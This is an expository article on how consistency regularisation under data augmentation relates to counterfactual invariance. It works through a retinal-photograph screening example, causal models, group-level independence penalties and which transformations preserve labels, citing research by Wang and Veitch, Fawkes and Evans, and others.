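# Consistency regularisation under data augmentation and counterfactually invariant representations

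## Background: transformed inputs, consistency penalties and causes of the data

Consistency regularisation trains a machine-learning model to give the same or nearly the same output for an input and an altered copy of it, such as a photograph and a darker version of that photograph. Making such copies, for example by cropping, rotating or recolouring images or by paraphrasing text, is called data augmentation. Counterfactual invariance is a concept from the study of cause and effect. A model is counterfactually invariant to an irrelevant cause of its input if its output would have been the same had that cause been different. This property concerns inputs that were never observed, such as the photograph that would have been taken in dimmer light, whereas consistency regularisation uses copies that a program makes from an existing input. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of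 Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, proved that under ideal conditions consistency regularisation also produces counterfactual invariance.

### A photograph of a retina

The running example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. A nurse photographs the patient's eye, and a model uses the photograph to estimate the probability that the patient has the disease. The photograph is the input, X, and the patient's true condition is the label, Y. The model first computes a set of features from the photograph, which in a neural network might be the outputs of the second-to-last layer. These features are the representation, φ(X), and the model computes the probability from them alone.

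Many things besides disease affect the photograph. Wang and Veitch mention the lighting in the room, wear on the camera and whether the nurse used eye drops to widen the pupil. We use Z for the lighting. Bad lighting does not cause retinopathy, but a model can still use it to predict the disease if the two are associated in the training data. Wang and Veitch suppose that they might be, because nurses may leave the light on more often for patients who see poorly. They call Z a spurious factor when it causes X, does not cause Y, and is statistically associated with Y. Both conditions on Y are needed, because a good model should use Z if it causes the disease, and an ordinary model would gain nothing from using Z if it had no association with the disease.

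In Wang and Veitch's account, a non-causal association between Z and Y comes from a hidden common cause, U, which influences both. The eyesight example doesn't fit this account if retinopathy itself has dimmed the patient's sight, because the disease then affects the lamp and there is no third variable. Age would be a common cause if older patients had the disease more often and also, for unrelated reasons, saw less well, so that nurses left the light on for them.

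In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are old. Of the old, 40% have retinopathy, and nurses leave the light on for 80%. Of the young, 10% have retinopathy, and nurses leave the light on for 30%. Among all patients photographed with the light on, about 32% then have the disease, against 17% of those photographed in the dark. A model trained in this clinic can therefore improve its predictions by using the brightness of the photograph. In a second clinic, 90% of patients are old, but the rates within each age group are the same. The two percentages become 39% and 32%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 7. Each clinic is a domain, a setting with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Wang and Veitch study domains that share the same causal relations and differ only in the distribution of U.

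*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) lists both a hidden common cause and selection as possible sources of such an association. Under selection, a case enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both Z and Y. If a clinic kept dark photographs only when the damage was clearly visible, darkness and disease would be associated in its archive whatever the age of its patients.

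The direction of causation between photograph and label also matters. To determine it, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a laboratory result from a biopsy, so there the disease is a cause of the image. It would change a tumour outline that a radiologist draws by eye on the scan, so there the image is a cause of the label. In the retina example, Y is the patient's true condition, so it is a cause of the image, as in the biopsy case. If Y were instead a specialist's reading of the same photograph, the photograph would be a cause of Y, and poor lighting could then affect Y by influencing the specialist.

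The example comes from the use of Google's retinopathy system in eleven clinics in Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede (2020) reported in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied among the clinics and could impair the images. In practice, the problem was often that the system rejected images. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the designers had set it to reject images below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of all images. The association between lighting and disease is Wang and Veitch's supposition, and they present the example as idealised.

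### Two uses for the altered copies

Castro and colleagues describe data augmentation as applying random, controlled perturbations that produce further plausible data points. Here t denotes one such perturbation, such as darkening a photograph by a third, and t(x) denotes the darkened copy of the photograph x.

The older practice, augmentation-only training, adds t(x) to the training set with the label of x, as though it were another patient's photograph. Training then minimises the average loss over originals and transformed copies, where the loss measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the correct label. This loss does not compare f(x) with f(t(x)). Training moves both outputs towards the same label, so they come to agree only to the extent that both get close to it.

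The alternative is to keep the photograph and its copy together as a pair and to penalise disagreement between the two outputs directly. The quantity to minimise becomes

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + λ · E[d(f(X), f(t(X)))]

Here ℓ is the loss, E is the average over the data and the random choice of t, and d measures the discrepancy between the two outputs and is zero when they coincide. The second term is the consistency penalty, weighted by λ. A larger λ penalises disagreement more heavily relative to wrong answers. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty to the representation φ instead of the output and lets λ grow without limit. The penalty then becomes an exact constraint, φ(x) = φ(t(x)) for every allowed t, called hard consistency. This is stricter than requiring the outputs to agree, because two different sets of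 features can lead to the same prediction.

Two common choices of d are the squared distance between the output vectors and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution q approximates another, p, and equals the sum of p·log(p/q) over the possible labels. Suppose the model gives a probability of disease of 0.9 for the photograph and 0.6 for its darkened copy. The squared distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.18. The KL divergence is about 0.23 from the first to the second and about 0.31 in the opposite direction, so using KL requires deciding which output to treat as p. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang and Wu (2022) compared several popular penalties in synthetic experiments and favoured squared distance. The choice matters less for invariance,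 because both measures are zero exactly when the outputs are equal, and the limit of hard consistency is therefore the same.

The penalty contains no label, so it can be computed on unlabelled photographs, but it measures only whether the model's predictions agree. A model that gave 0.6 for both photographs of a diseased eye would incur no penalty, and neither would one that gave 0.6 for every photograph.

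### Where the penalty came from

Researchers first wanted the consistency penalty because it needs no labels. Labels are expensive, especially in medicine, while unlabelled images are plentiful, so semi-supervised learning tries to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Yang and colleagues trace the idea of the penalty to a 2014 paper by Bachman and co-authors. Two 2016 papers gave it the form that became popular.

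Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, observed that a network may produce different outputs when it processes the same image twice. The image may have been randomly transformed, and training methods such as dropout, which switches off random units, also add randomness. They passed each image through the network four or five times and penalised the squared differences between all pairs of outputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 labelled images misclassified 5.44% of the test digits. Adding the penalty, computed on all the training images without their labels, reduced the error to 0.76%. They did not transform the images in that experiment. The passes differed only through randomness inside the network, which plays no part in how a handwritten digit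 is produced, so the penalty did not train the network to ignore a factor in the world that affects the images.

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran each image through the network twice, each time with different random augmentation and dropout. With 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, supervised training with augmentation had an error of 34.85%, and their method had an error of 12.36%. They had to raise the weight of the consistency penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, because the network otherwise tended to get stuck in a degenerate solution that classified nothing meaningfully. Sajjadi and colleagues had met a related problem, and added a second loss term that forces each prediction towards a single class.

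Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept this framework but improved the transformations, replacing small random noise with strong image distortions and, for text, back-translation, in which a program paraphrases a sentence by translating it into French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews, they reached an error of 4.20% on a standard sentiment test, lower than the best earlier model, which had 25,000 labels. They measured the discrepancy by cross-entropy, while *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes the same method as using KL divergence. The two are equivalent in effect because Xie and colleagues hold the output for the original fixed while they adjust the output for the transformed copy, so cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a constant.

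Xie and colleagues also explained why the method should work. In their explanation, two examples are connected if a transformation can turn one into the other. If no transformation changes the true label, all the examples in a connected cluster share a label, so one labelled example per cluster is enough to label the rest. Better transformations connect more examples and leave fewer clusters to label. The explanation requires only that a transformed copy have the same label as its original. For a photograph of a diseased retina, the copy could be a darkened version or a photograph of somebody else's diseased retina. For Xie and colleagues, the ideal transformation could reach every other example of the same category. Their explanation does not involve lighting, hidden common causes or what a photograph would have looked like under other conditions. These papers aimed for accuracy with few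 labels and made no causal claim.

### Three questions about a dark photograph

To state such a claim one needs a description of how the data come about. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use structural causal models for this purpose. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the retina photograph four equations will do:

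U = ε₁,  Y = g(U, ε₂),  Z = h(U, ε₃),  X = k(Y, Z, ε₄)

Age is determined outside the model. Disease and lighting both depend on age. The photograph depends on disease and lighting, and ε₄ stands for everything else that affected it, such as the angle of the eye and the pattern of the patient's vessels. The equations run from cause to effect, so changing the lighting changes the photograph, but editing the photograph does not change the lighting.

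Suppose first that a doctor sees a photograph so dark that the lamp must have been off. The darkness is evidence about the patient because, in the invented clinic with equal numbers of old and young, nurses mostly switch the lamp off for the young, who are mostly healthy. The probability of disease therefore drops from the clinic's average of 25% to 17%. The doctor has only selected the patients with dark photographs, without changing how the lamp was used.

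Suppose instead that the clinic's manager orders that all photographs be taken in the dark. In the model, this intervention, usually written do(Z = dark), replaces the equation for Z with Z = dark and leaves the other three equations unchanged. Lighting no longer depends on age, so a dark photograph is no longer a sign of youth, and the probability of disease given do(Z = dark) is 25%, the same as for the clinic as a whole. This differs from the probability given an observed dark photograph because the intervention removes the link between U and Z.

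The manager's order applies to all patients and results in a varied collection of dark photographs of many eyes. A counterfactual instead concerns one eye at one moment, such as what this photograph, taken with the lamp on, would have looked like in the dark. Kaddour and colleagues describe how to compute this in three steps: infer the noise terms from the actual photograph (here the angle of the eye and the pattern of the vessels), set the lighting to dark, and run the equations forward with the same noise terms. The result is the potential outcome X(dark). In general, X(z) is the input that would have been observed had Z been set to z, with all else unchanged. In the model above, X(z) = k(Y, z, ε₄), with the patient's own Y and ε₄. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with the background of a picture. Intervening on the background yields a diverse set of images, while the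 counterfactual yields one that looks identical to the original except for its background.

Nobody can observe X(dark) and X(bright) together, because the lamp was either on or off when the nurse pressed the shutter. Researchers therefore have to construct the missing photograph. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) construct such images for chest X-rays, using an image generator built on a structural causal model. They change the patient's sex and age, hold the inferred noise fixed, and produce sixteen versions of each image. When they took a classifier for fluid around the lungs from one hospital collection to another, these changes flipped 14% of its decisions on average. This figure depends on the generator's accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, because errors in the generated images can also flip decisions.

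Data augmentation constructs the missing photograph much more crudely. Darkening every pixel by a third may produce something close to X(dark), or it may miss an effect of a dark room, such as a wider pupil. A consistency penalty makes a model's outputs agree on the copies that the program produces, whereas counterfactual invariance to the lighting, Z, requires them to agree on X(z) for every z. When does agreement across transformed inputs amount to counterfactual invariance to Z?

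## What counterfactual invariance requires

Answering this takes an exact definition. Veitch and colleagues call a function f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) almost surely, for all values z and z' of Z

"Almost surely" permits exceptions only if their total probability is zero. In the retina example, the model must give the same output for a photograph of the same eye under every possible lighting. It may give different outputs for two patients with the same disease, because the condition compares only photographs of the same eye.

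The definition of counterfactual invariance does not involve the label Y, so a model that returns 0.25 for every photograph satisfies it but is useless. Wang and Veitch therefore look for the invariant representation that best predicts Y. How well it can predict Y depends on how much of the photograph is unaffected by the lighting.

The invariant part of X is a variable, computable from X, such that a function f is counterfactually invariant exactly when f(X) can be computed from that variable alone. It is therefore the most detailed invariant feature of X. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a small example in which X = N + 2Z, where N is a coin flip (0 or 1) and Z is also 0 or 1. Changing Z from 0 to 1 turns an input of 0 into 2, and an input of 1 into 3. An invariant function must therefore give 0 and 2 the same output, and 1 and 3 the same output, but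 can otherwise vary freely. The invariant part of X is whether X is odd or even.

Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant part exists whenever Z is discrete, such as whether a lamp is on or off, and that a weaker technical condition also suffices. Their proof uses the information that one can compute both from the observed X and from the full set of potential outcomes, because that set is the same whatever value Z took. The argument also requires every unit to have had some chance of receiving each value of Z. If nurses always lit pale retinas and never lit dark ones, one could tell from the set of potential outcomes whether the retina was pale, and therefore how bright the actual photograph was, even though brightness is not invariant to the lamp. Existence also guarantees very little, because the invariant part may be a constant.

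### Conditions that compare groups instead of individuals

One of X(dark) and X(bright) is always missing. Replacing the definition with a condition on groups of patients would avoid this problem, but it can go wrong. Fawkes and Evans show how, using a binary variable that equals Z XOR a fair coin, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal.

In a retinal version of this example, half of the patients have pale retinas and half have dark ones, independently of disease, age and lighting. A bad model refers only patients with pale retinas to a specialist when the lamp is on, and only patients with dark retinas when it is off. It refers half of the patients under either lighting, so comparing referral rates with the lamp on and off shows no difference. But switching the lamp would reverse the model's decision for every patient.

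| Condition | What must be equal | Does the bad model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(z)) and f(X(z')) for each unit | No |
| Equality under intervention | Distributions of f(X) under do(Z = z) and do(Z = z') | Yes |
| Distributional counterfactual invariance, given W | Distributions of f(X(z)) and f(X(z')) among units with the same W | Yes, unless W reveals the retina's colour |
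| Independence of f(X) and Z | Distributions of f(X) among units observed with z and with z' | Yes |
| Independence of f(X) and Z given Y | The same, among units with the same label | Yes |

The distributional condition in the third row comes from *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, by Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues. Its strength depends on W, the set of observed variables it conditions on. Fawkes and Evans proved that it is equivalent to the individual condition when W includes the actual lighting and the model's actual output. For example, among patients the model referred with the lamp on, the output under light is "refer" for everyone. If their outputs in the dark have the same distribution, those must all be "refer" too.

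### Which independence to expect

The group conditions are still useful as tests, because an invariant function must satisfy some of them. Veitch and colleagues showed that the conditions it must satisfy depend on the direction of causation between X and Y.

A perfect model for the first clinic would detect retinopathy in any lighting and output the patient's true condition. Its results would be positive more often with the lamp on, because the disease is more common among those patients (32% against 17%). Its output would therefore be invariant to the lighting but not independent of it, and a penalty that enforced unconditional independence would penalise the model. Among patients with the disease, however, the result would be positive whether the lamp was on or off. Where the label causes the input, as here, counterfactual invariance implies that f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

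The paper's example of the opposite causal direction is a product review. Readers vote on whether the text X is helpful, so the text is a cause of the label Y, and Z is the text's sentiment. Sentiment and helpfulness may share a common cause, such as the type of product. If they do, and nobody has selected the reviews by sentiment and helpfulness, an invariant f(X) is independent of Z without conditioning on Y. If there is selection but no common cause, f(X) is again independent of Z given Y, provided that Z is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once Z and the invariant part of X are known.

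Fawkes and Evans derive all of these from one rule: f(X) must be independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, a set of variables that accounts for all the non-causal association between Z and f(X). In the retina example, either the patient's age or the diagnosis would be a valid adjustment set. The rule also covers more complicated graphs. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are restrictive. If Z and the invariant part of X had a further common cause, their penalties would discard more information than necessary.

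These penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. The marginal penalty is the distance between the model's outputs for inputs with Z = 0 and with Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures this distance within each label and adds the results. Neither penalty requires counterfactual inputs. Veitch and colleagues used these penalties when training BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

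In their cleanest experiment, they created Z themselves. They flipped a coin for each of 100,000 reviews and, depending on the result, attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The label was whether the review gave a high score, and they made it match the coin in 30% of the training reviews, so that the suffix helped to predict it. They knew the true counterfactual of every review, which is the same text with the other suffix. The score causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the better choice in theory. With it, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, against 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the model less sensitive to the suffix, but considerably less accurate.

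They then took real sentiment as Z, with the star rating as a proxy, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives, a rough substitute for counterfactuals. The penalty that matched the causal direction again reduced sensitivity to the swaps, whereas the marginal penalty increased it for a task in which the label (whether the product was tagged as clothing) caused the text. They also tried a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words such as "not" are a misleading clue. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and clue, but the marginal penalty did not.

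The penalties can bring a network close to invariance, and the choice of penalty matters. But the XOR model would have satisfied both penalties perfectly. The experiments succeeded because training did not arrive at a solution of that kind, and the researchers could check this only because they could make counterfactual reviews.

### Why unpaired data cannot settle the matter

Fawkes and Evans replied that independence, even when it holds exactly, puts no bound on how often f(X(z)) equals f(X(z')). Their argument fits into a model with two binary variables. Let Z be the lamp, let the output be "refer" or "do not refer", and suppose that the lamp and the output have no common cause. Every patient then belongs to one of four types, according to what the model would do in each lighting. Suppose also that the model declines to refer a share p of patients with the lamp on and the same share with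 it off, so that output and lighting are independent. The shares of the four types must then be:

| The model would refer the patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| in neither lighting | λ |
| in both | 1 − 2p + λ |
| only with the lamp on | p − λ |
| only with the lamp off | p − λ |

The number λ can lie anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. Observed outputs and lightings determine p, but every permitted λ fits them equally well. The share of patients who would get the same decision in both lightings is the sum of the first two rows, 1 − 2p + 2λ. If p = ½, this share can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 at λ = 0, which gives the XOR model that reverses every decision when the lighting changes, and 1 at λ = ½, where the model is perfectly invariant.

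For other values of p, the agreement cannot fall below |2p − 1|. If the model refers 10% of patients in each lighting, at least 80% of patients must get the same decision in both. This minimum comes from the low referral rate, not from independence. Agreement can be this high even when the model refers entirely different patients in the light and in the dark.

Only λ = p gives invariance. Fawkes and Evans generalise this point: among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those that are also invariant have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would be invariant with probability zero. Passing an independence test is therefore weak evidence of invariance. The result does not prove that a penalised network will fail, because training does not draw functions at random.

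Quinzan and colleagues obtain a sufficient condition by also assuming that the causal graph is known and that different values of the noise always produce different observed values, so the noise can be determined from the data. Their penalty, HSCIC, uses kernels (functions that measure similarity between data points) to measure how strongly the prediction depends on Z and the other observed variables, given an adjustment set S. It can handle continuous variables and several values of Z at once. As they increased the penalty's weight in simulations with known counterfactuals, the variance of predictions across counterfactuals approached zero and prediction error increased.

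The condition is demanding, because if a prediction is a fixed function of all these variables and is independent of the others given S, then S alone must determine it. One of their experiments used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images of simple shapes, and aimed for invariance to horizontal position. Meeting the condition exactly would have required the prediction to depend only on shape and vertical position, and not on scale, colour or orientation.

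*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on systems that predict the results of actions, gives a continuous version of the XOR example. Let the outcome of one action be U, a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome of the alternative could be either U or 1 − U, and each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both cases. But if the first action led to 0.9, the alternative would have led to 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The paper proves that no amount of such data and no size of model can determine which case holds without further assumptions.

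One assumption that resolves it is that the action and the hidden factors affect the outcome separately. The paper's example is a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, then over a short time a change of heading moves the boat by nearly the same amount whatever the current. Adding the average effect of the change to the boat's actual position therefore estimates where it would have been on the other heading. In four simulators, this raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method fails when the hidden factor scales the effect of the action, as a worn motor does. By the same reasoning, it would work for a lamp that brightened every photograph equally, but not if darkness also widened some patients' pupils much more than others'.

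Pairs supply the missing information. Given both X(z) and X(z') for a sample of patients, one can count how often the outputs agree, which estimates 1 − 2p + 2λ and so determines λ. A single pair would reveal the XOR model's failure, which millions of unpaired photographs could not do. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, base a training method on this count. Their pairs show, for example, the same handwritten digit in two colours. When the fraction of pairs with conflicting predictions exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the ordinary training step so that a correction for the disagreement dominates. It often needs pairs amounting to less than 3% of the training data. Making pairs still requires causal knowledge, because whoever edits an image or applies a transformation has to know that the change corresponds to a change in Z alone.

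### When only constants are invariant

Even with perfect pairs, an invariant model may have nothing useful to learn. Fawkes and Evans proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it depends only on variables unaffected by Z. If Z affects every input variable, only constant functions are invariant.

If some unit could have produced x under one value of Z and x' under another, then f(x) must equal f(x'). If a different unit could have produced x' and x'' in the same way, then f(x') must equal f(x''), so f(x) must equal f(x'') even if no single unit could have produced both x and x''. An invariant function must therefore be constant on any set of inputs linked by such a chain. For discrete inputs, the invariant part of X is a label that records which linked set x belongs to.

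In the example X = N + 2Z, the linked sets are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. If changing Z turns 0 into 3 instead of 2 for one unit in a million, the two sets join and only constant functions are invariant. A typical discrete model gives positive probability to every such response, so all values of X are linked.

In 1973 Gács and Körner studied a similar problem in information theory. They asked how much two random variables have in common, counting only what can be computed exactly from either one alone. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes their solution using a graph with an edge between any two values that can occur together. The common quantity is the connected component that contains both values. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, point out that this quantity carries no information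 for most distributions of practical interest. Two jointly normal variables, however strongly correlated, have nothing in common in this sense unless each determines the other.

If the two variables are X(dark) and X(bright), counterfactual invariance is even stricter, because it requires applying the same function to both. In the XOR example, each potential outcome determines the other, so they share one bit. But extracting that bit takes one function for X(dark) and its negation for X(bright), so no single non-constant function gives the same value on both.

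How noise affects invariance depends on whether it would have been the same under another value of Z. Suppose that the lamp adds a fixed amount of brightness to every pixel, and that the camera noise in this shot would have been identical in the dark. The difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels is then invariant, noise included. If each lighting would instead have come with fresh, normally distributed noise in every pixel, any photograph could have been the counterpart of any other, and only constant functions are exactly invariant. The choice between these assumptions is part of the causal model and cannot be tested using photographs.

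Exact invariance is therefore fragile. Gács and Körner's common information is discontinuous, as *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes, so a tiny change in the probabilities can destroy it. Approximate invariance is more robust. In the one-in-a-million example, whether X is odd or even stays the same for all but one unit in a million. Similarly, an average over thousands of pixels hardly changes when the noise is redrawn. In practice, the rate or size of disagreement is more informative than whether invariance holds exactly.

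The same difficulty arises in research on fairness. If Z is race or sex instead of lighting, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues had already defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They recommended using only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be few or none, as *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) observes. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one workaround, which is to average the representations of the actual person and the counterfactual versions before predicting. This does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because the average depends on all the potential outcomes, not just the observed one. The method requires a causal model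 to supply the unobserved outcomes.

A digital photograph has finitely many possible values, so Fawkes and Evans's theorem applies to it. But "almost all models" here includes models in which changing the lamp could turn a picture of any retina into a picture of any other. Optics rules these out, and the model for a real lamp may well be one of the theorem's measure-zero exceptions. Fawkes and Evans leave open which models outside the discrete case have non-constant invariant functions.

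For images, one must be able to recover the content from the picture whatever the value of Z. Write X(z) = k(c, z), where c stands for everything about the eye and the shot other than the lighting. If two different values of c never produce the same picture, even under different lightings, then each linked set contains only pictures with the same c, and c is the invariant part. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, use a related result for pairs of images. If each image is an invertible function of some shared factors and some private ones, all independent of each other, the shared factors are exactly what the two images have in common. Their network correctly separated shared from private factors in computer-drawn scenes, where the colours of the floor, wall and object differed within a pair and the other factors stayed fixed.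 Such scenes satisfy the condition easily because a program draws them from a handful of factors.

Real data satisfy this condition only in part. Suppose a room can be so dark that small haemorrhages do not show up in a photograph of the eye. An eye with haemorrhages and an otherwise identical eye without them then produce the same dark photograph. Invariance requires the model to give the same output for each eye's bright and dark photographs. Because the two dark photographs are identical, the model must also give the same output for both bright ones, which means ignoring the haemorrhages even where they are plainly visible.

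Text has the same problem. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, wanted to diagnose patients from clinical notes without relying on the caregiver's writing style. They used a language model to rewrite each note as other caregivers might have written it, which gave better accuracy on data from other settings than earlier methods for learning invariant predictors. Their theory assumes that one can compute the relevant content, free of style, from the note. But in one of their examples, one caregiver always records blood pressure and another rarely does. If the second might have written any of the notes, an invariant model must treat a note with a high reading like the same note with no reading, and therefore like the same note with a normal reading. The model then can't use blood pressure, however useful it is for the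 diagnosis.

How much remains therefore depends on the range of values Z can take. If a clinic made it impossible to photograph an eye in a room that dark, the link between the two eyes would disappear, and the haemorrhages would again belong to the invariant part.

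## Which transformations preserve the label

A program that darkens photographs can supply the missing pairs only if it does what a dimmer lamp would have done. This is the first premise of Wang and Veitch's theorem. Wang and Veitch call a transformation t label-preserving if for each value z there is a value z' such that

t(X(z)) = X(z') almost surely

The paper's example is a program t that rotates every picture by 30 degrees. If Z is the picture's angle from the vertical, then t(X(z)) = X(z + 30). The label Y does not appear in this condition, but it stays the same because Z does not cause Y.

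### Two other definitions

*Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the label instead, assuming that Y = m(g(X), η), where the causal feature g(X) is the part of the input that determines the label and η is noise independent of it. A causal invariant transformation is any T with g(T(x)) = g(x). In a photograph of a cow, the causal feature might be the animal's profile. We can see that replacing the background leaves the profile unchanged, even though we can't specify which pixels make it up. In this model the input causes the label. That fits when the label is a specialist's reading of a retina photograph, but not when it is the patient's true condition.

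Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, use nearly the same condition, f(t(x)) = f(x), where f is the function through which the input affects the outcome. They show that such augmentation amounts to intervening on the process that generates the input. The augmentation can reduce the bias from a hidden common cause if it alters the spurious features.

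Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe how the image comes about. They write it as x = f(h_d, h_y), where h_d stands for features that the domain causes and h_y for features that the label causes. Their condition, intervention-augmentation equivariance, is

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

Altering the finished image must give the same result as intervening on h_d and then making the image.

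Hue is a good illustration because it is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Let h_d be the ink colour of a handwritten digit and h_y its shape. Rotating the hue of a red 7 by 120° gives the same green 7 the writer would have produced with a green pen. Rotating the hue is equivalent to changing the ink for every shape and every angle, because it changes h_d and leaves h_y alone. This equivalence would not hold if h_d were the colour of the lamp. Rotating the hue of a photograph of a green leaf by 120° turns the leaf blue, but a red lamp would make the leaf look almost black.

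Wang and Veitch's condition is the strictest of the three. Suppose that x = f(h_d, h_y) and that Z affects the image only through h_d. If t(X(z)) = X(z'), then t gives h_d the value it would have had under z' and leaves h_y unchanged, so Ilse and colleagues' condition, intervention-augmentation equivariance, holds. If g recovers h_y from the image, then g(t(x)) = g(x), so t is also a causal invariant transformation. Neither implication holds in reverse. Tinting a retina photograph bright green satisfies Ilse and colleagues' condition if hue belongs to h_d, but it fails Wang and Veitch's because no lamp in the clinic could have produced that tint. Stamping a purple star in an empty corner leaves g(x) unchanged, but it fails Ilse and colleagues' condition because no value of h_d would have produced the star.

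Impossible images like these are a problem only when augmentation turns two eyes with different labels into the same image, because hard consistency then forces the model to give both eyes the same representation.

### Keeping the label is not enough

In everyday use, a transformation preserves the label if a person would give the transformed copy the same label as the original. Xie and colleagues needed only this condition to explain consistency training. But a transformation can meet this condition and still change more than Z.

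Suppose a patch of healthy retina has a pixel value of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a faint haemorrhage on it has a value of 34. Multiplying both by two thirds gives about 27 and 23, so the haemorrhage remains visible. Subtracting 45 instead, and replacing negative values with zero, turns both black. If the patient also has large haemorrhages elsewhere, a specialist would still diagnose retinopathy from the darkened image. But if the faint haemorrhage is the only sign of disease, the darkened image is identical to that of a healthy eye that otherwise looks the same, so hard consistency requires the model to make the same prediction for both originals.

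Consistency under label-preserving transformations requires only that a representation be counterfactually invariant. The constraint is too strong if a transformation changes the lighting but also erases lesions, because it then rules out representations that use the lesions. The resulting model may ignore the lighting perfectly, but it loses information about the disease. *SynCo* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of data at once, gives a condition that would exclude such a transformation: given the altered copy, the original must contain no further information about the label.

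Ilse and colleagues trained models on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, including dogs, elephants and people. Training with random rotations drastically lowered accuracy, even though a rotated dog is still a dog. Their explanation is that animals and people are usually upright in pictures, and a model trained without rotations uses this. They concluded that "label-preserving" in the everyday sense does not adequately describe useful augmentation.

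An elephant's colour raises the same issue. Anyone would call a red elephant an elephant, but its greyness comes from its species and not from the lighting, so a program that colours only the animal red removes a real clue. Rotating the hue would do nothing, because pure grey has no hue. Whether a model should use the clue depends on the choice of Z. If Z is the medium, and the elephant could have appeared in a pencil sketch, an invariant model has to ignore its colour anyway. Cues in a language model's prompt that are sometimes correct pose a similar problem.

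Wang and Veitch point out that changing a bird's colour may change its species, in which case even a person would label it differently.

| Transformation | Would a person keep the label? | Could a change in Z alone have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the brightness of a retina photograph by two thirds (Z = lighting) | Yes | Roughly, if pupil size is unaffected |
| Darkening it until a faint haemorrhage disappears (Z = lighting) | Only if other signs remain | Not unless the room could be that dark |
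| Colouring only the elephant red (Z = lighting) | Yes | No |
| Recolouring a bird whose species depends on colour (Z = lighting) | No | No |
| Turning a 6 upside down (Z = angle of the page) | No | Yes |

### A 6 turned upside down

The last row looks wrong. Wang, Yi and colleagues give rotation as an example of a transformation that leaves the causal meaning of a handwritten digit unchanged, but turning a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9. If the label is what a reader sees, this contradicts their own definition, because g determines the label and must therefore differ between a 6 and a 9.

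The answer is different if the label is the digit that the writer meant. Let Z be the angle at which the page lay on the scanner. A 6 scanned upside down is then exactly X(180°), and the writer still meant a 6, so the rotation satisfies Wang and Veitch's condition. Requiring invariance to every angle is still a problem, because it links 6s to 9s. Allowing only the angles at which pages usually lie, perhaps within 30 degrees of upright, would remove the link.

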